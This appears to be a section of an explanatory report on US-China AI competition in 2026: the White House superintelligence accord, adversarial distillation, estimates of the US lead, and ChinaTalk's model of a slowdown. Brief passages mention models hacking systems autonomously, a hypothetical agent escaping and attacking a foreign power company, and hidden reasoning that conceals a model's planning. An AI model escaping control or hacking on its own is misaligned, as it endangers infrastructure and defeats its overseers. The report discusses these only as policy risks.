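The argument was strongest in September 2026, after Amodei's essay. On 13 September Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", as TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reported. He did not mind if the companies slowed down by themselves. Trump said the same day that "who wins AI wins", but accepted that there could be guardrails. Later that month, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?*, Johnson called opposition to new data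 centres a "Chinese psyop". The social network X had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, but only about 200 had posted anything relevant to that debate. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of Americans supported slowing AI development, and respondents cared much more about safety than about global competition.

Trump's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* (IANS) reports that each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. The controls cover biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into systems on their own. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. *Trump's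 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing".

The accord is a real commitment to more safety work, and its four layers of checks go further than the promises companies made to Biden in 2023, but it has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster. At the signing, Trump said there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place, which in the 2013 model's terms describes very high enmity.

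### How much work does the argument do?

It is hard to say how many American AI rules were dropped because of rivalry with China. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) showed that politicians have used the race to justify very different policies. Brett Guthrie, a senior House Republican, cited China's high-speed railways in a hearing about broadband permits. Many of the same politicians oppose regulation of most industries, so some would probably have opposed AI rules anyway. Trump also cancelled Biden's order on AI before R1 caused alarm.

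The argument about competition with China also fails fairly often. The Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws, and California and New York both passed frontier AI laws after lawmakers had heard the argument many times. It has succeeded mainly in Congress, which has passed no general AI law, but Congress would do nothing by default even without the argument.

The argument is also much weaker against some rules than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* listed what safety advocates were asking for in 2025: published safety policies, protection for whistleblowers, and tests of whether a model could help cause mass casualties. These measures cost little compared with training a frontier model. A moratorium would cost far more, but Johnson grouped the two together in his remarks, rejecting both a moratorium and "hyper" regulation.

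China's experience weakens the argument that regulation makes a country lose the AI race. Chinese companies must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launching a public chatbot, yet their models have stayed within months of American ones. The comparison has limits, because the CAC tests mostly for forbidden content and does not restrict training, but it shows that developers can remain competitive when they face checks before release.

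### Scarce chips, open models and distillation

Chinese laboratories have much less computing power than American ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment* cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimated that export controls raise Chinese companies' computing costs by around 60%. When DeepSeek released its V4 model, it had too few chips to serve large numbers of customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

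Limited computing capacity helps explain why Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights. A company that cannot serve the whole world from its own data centres can let others run its models on theirs. Publishing weights also helps little-known companies win users they would otherwise struggle to reach, but it does not earn much. China's six leading AI companies together make about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *China's AI runs on American chips*.

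Beijing's support for open models is probably the clearest case of rivalry weakening safety in practice on the Chinese side. Beijing supported openness for years because it spread Chinese technology, despite TC260's warnings about open models. The export list that the government proposed in October 2026 could change that, and rivalry is also one reason for the list.

Openness might in theory reduce racing between laboratories. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave much out, and American companies mostly do not reciprocate, so Chinese openness has not had this effect.

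The other response to scarcity is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. CNAS (2026) explains that this is an ordinary technique. Companies use it to make small versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is about "adversarial" distillation, which a company does without the model owner's permission.

In April 2026, Helen Toner of CSET told the US Senate that Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models (Toner, 2026). The American companies considered this a breach of their terms of service, a contractual matter, but the White House treated it as more serious. A memo that month by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, named China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International, an association of security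 professionals. Congress began work on bills, but by September the administration had not sanctioned any company for distillation.

Chinese scholars answered that Washington was punishing a normal practice. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation "widely accepted" and places the accusations in the context of rivalry. The paper is right about the technique but does not address the question of permission. The Commerce Ministry's claim that the charges were groundless is harder to defend. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, found Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe distillation, including the adversarial kind.

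The rivalry has had side effects on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers so that rivals cannot copy it. This also hides the reasoning from outside researchers, and reading it is one of the better ways to notice that a model is planning something it should not.

### Did rivalry loosen Chinese rules?

Rivalry most plausibly influenced China's decision to soften its chatbot regulation in 2023, though fear of falling behind explains only part of that change. Rivalry is less likely to be why China shelved its AI law, since more urgent economic work explains that decision more directly.

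The record only partly fits the theory that fear of the United States set China's AI rules. If it had, the rules should have relaxed most when China felt weakest and tightened when it felt strong. China did introduce new rules on labelling and AI companions after DeepSeek's R1 raised its confidence in early 2025, but the State Council also dropped the draft AI law from its programme that year. The labelling and companion rules can also be explained more simply as responses to fake content and lonely users.

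The Party has hardly loosened content control since 2022. It did not let chatbots discuss politics freely after ChatGPT, the US chip controls or DeepSeek's R1, although the filters make Chinese products worse for some users and take developers' time. The government did relax duties that would have stopped companies from launching, but domestic growth explains more of this than rivalry does. The AI Plus targets concern the use of AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and would make sense for a government with a slowing economy and no foreign rival.

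Rivalry seems to matter more for the rules Beijing has not written than for those it has. Beijing does not require testing for dangerous capabilities, and it opposed a slowdown partly because it thought Washington wanted to hold China back. Another possible reason is that Chinese officials generally believe standards and oversight can manage AI.

Rivalry can also make a government stricter. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wanted more safeguards at home partly because he feared the cyber abilities of American models. No particular rule can yet be traced to that fear, because China's binding measures of 2026 dealt with AI companions and ethics review.

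Chinese progress alarmed Washington in June, when Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the US and British governments jointly assessed its cyber abilities. The White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

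Most of the strict rules are aimed at the other country. Washington restricted chip exports and pursued those who distilled American models, and Beijing proposed limits on exporting its own models. Each government found it easier to write rules against the other's companies than rules to prevent accidents at its own. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, covers both kinds of rule, but they differ greatly in how they address loss of control.

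In the Tsinghua CISS collection, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If an American agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, the break-in would be an accident but would not look like one to Beijing. Both governments therefore have a selfish reason to make sure their own companies' agents don't escape.

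### How far ahead is the United States?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise unrestrained Chinese projects would overtake them. He asked for a lead "as large as possible", which doesn't specify a size. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research group GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

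Estimates of the American lead over China in AI differ by a factor of six. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index and compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same score. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* uses recent market data and reports a much smaller gap than before. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, argued that "every month counts" when the lead is so short.

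| Who | US lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | At least 12 months, maybe 18 | Not stated |
| Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours | 6 to 9 months | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023, between 4 and 14 | Index of test results, by public release |
| US and British governments, on Kimi K3 | About 6 months | Cyber abilities |
| AI Futures Project | 3 to 6 months | Computing power of the leading companies |
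| Asia Society | 2 to 3 months, down from 12 to 14 | Recent market data |

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI differ partly because they use different measures. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* defines the gap as the time one country takes to match another's capabilities, and judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. An index that combines many tests may give a different gap. Release dates also matter, because American companies sometimes keep their best models internal for months. The gap can also vary by subject, since a model can be close on chemistry questions but far behind on hacking.

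The best-supported estimate of the lead is six to seven months for public models. Trump's estimate is the outlier, though it may be closer to the truth for unreleased models. It is also at odds with his own conclusion, because a country with an 18-month lead can be far more cautious than one with a three-month lead. Since he claims the largest lead, he should be the least worried about slowing down.

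Some of the worry comes from factors that have little to do with frontier AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian notes that electricity does not make up for missing chips. Returning researchers get a lot of attention, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian thinks this worry lets people say "get ahead first" indefinitely.

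### What a slowdown would do to Chinese AI

ChinaTalk has calculated what would happen if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not. It depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American work. The steps are:

1. Chinese models are about six to seven months behind.
2. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated from past trends that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
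3. The actual lead is about half that. IFP attributed the difference, around 6.5 months, to distillation.
4. Without American models to learn from, China would therefore be 13 to 14 months behind.

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by following closely behind another. Distillation is one form of it. Chinese laboratories can also buy training material months later at a fraction of the price, read about methods others have already proved, and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that the true benefit is larger than 6.5 months. It also thinks the real lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest.

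The calculation covers two kinds of American restraint. In one, the government limits how much computing companies may use for research or how far they may use AI to automate it. The United States would then lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. If 16 times the computing is worth 13 months, as in the second step, each of the four doublings is worth a little over three. Halving American companies' computing would therefore reduce the underlying lead by roughly three months, and Chinese drafting would hide some of that loss. Selling China enough chips to double its computing would reduce the lead by the same amount.

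If companies keep developing AI but hold each new model back for, say, six more months of testing, Chinese companies would also wait six more months for something to copy, so the gap might stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk states that this delay would not slow AI down. It would do little about the risk from models inside the laboratory, where recursive self-improvement would start.

Several assumptions carry the result:

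- **Computing.** Past trends between computing and ability have to continue. If Chinese laboratories were much better at saving computing, the 13 months would shrink. ChinaTalk doubts this, since companies with more chips can run more experiments, and Chinese inventions spread to American companies too.
- **Distillation.** The evidence for 6.5 months is scarce, and ChinaTalk says so. It comes partly from DeepSeek's own experiments with R1.
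- **Access.** Chinese laboratories must keep getting American models to copy. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them, and resellers in China offer access through foreign proxies.

The most damaging criticism is about distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds its effect on the Chinese models mixed and hard to measure. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks a computer can check. The essay adds that China has plenty of experts who could write the same data by hand, at greater cost. If that is right,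 Chinese laboratories depend on American models less than the calculation assumes, and would lose less when the supply slowed.

Other writers defend the conclusion without relying on the exact figure. In *America First*, mtslive argues that laboratories which need frontier models to make progress would not automatically take the lead if the frontier slowed, but admits that much of the essay's evidence is "a few interesting tweets". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas leak from rich laboratories to poor ones. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But copying can only bring a laboratory level with the leader. To go further, it has to make its own advances, and Chinese laboratories would have to do so with about a sixteenth of the chips.

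The claim that slowing down hands China the lead is true of only some slowdowns. If the United States stopped AI development completely for years, Chinese companies would catch up and pass it, however few chips they had. A cut in computing power, or a few more months of testing, would probably leave the United States ahead. Nobody has tested this, and the danger of slowing down is greatest if AI soon speeds up AI research so much that a gap of a few months becomes decisive.

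The reassuring case is weakest for coding. A customer who uses an American model to write software sees each file it edits and each test it runs, even if the company hides the model's reasoning. Chinese laboratories can train on those actions and check the results automatically. According to ChinaTalk, they seem to have borrowed most in coding and to have come closest to the American frontier there. An AI would also need coding skill to attack networks or help build its successor.
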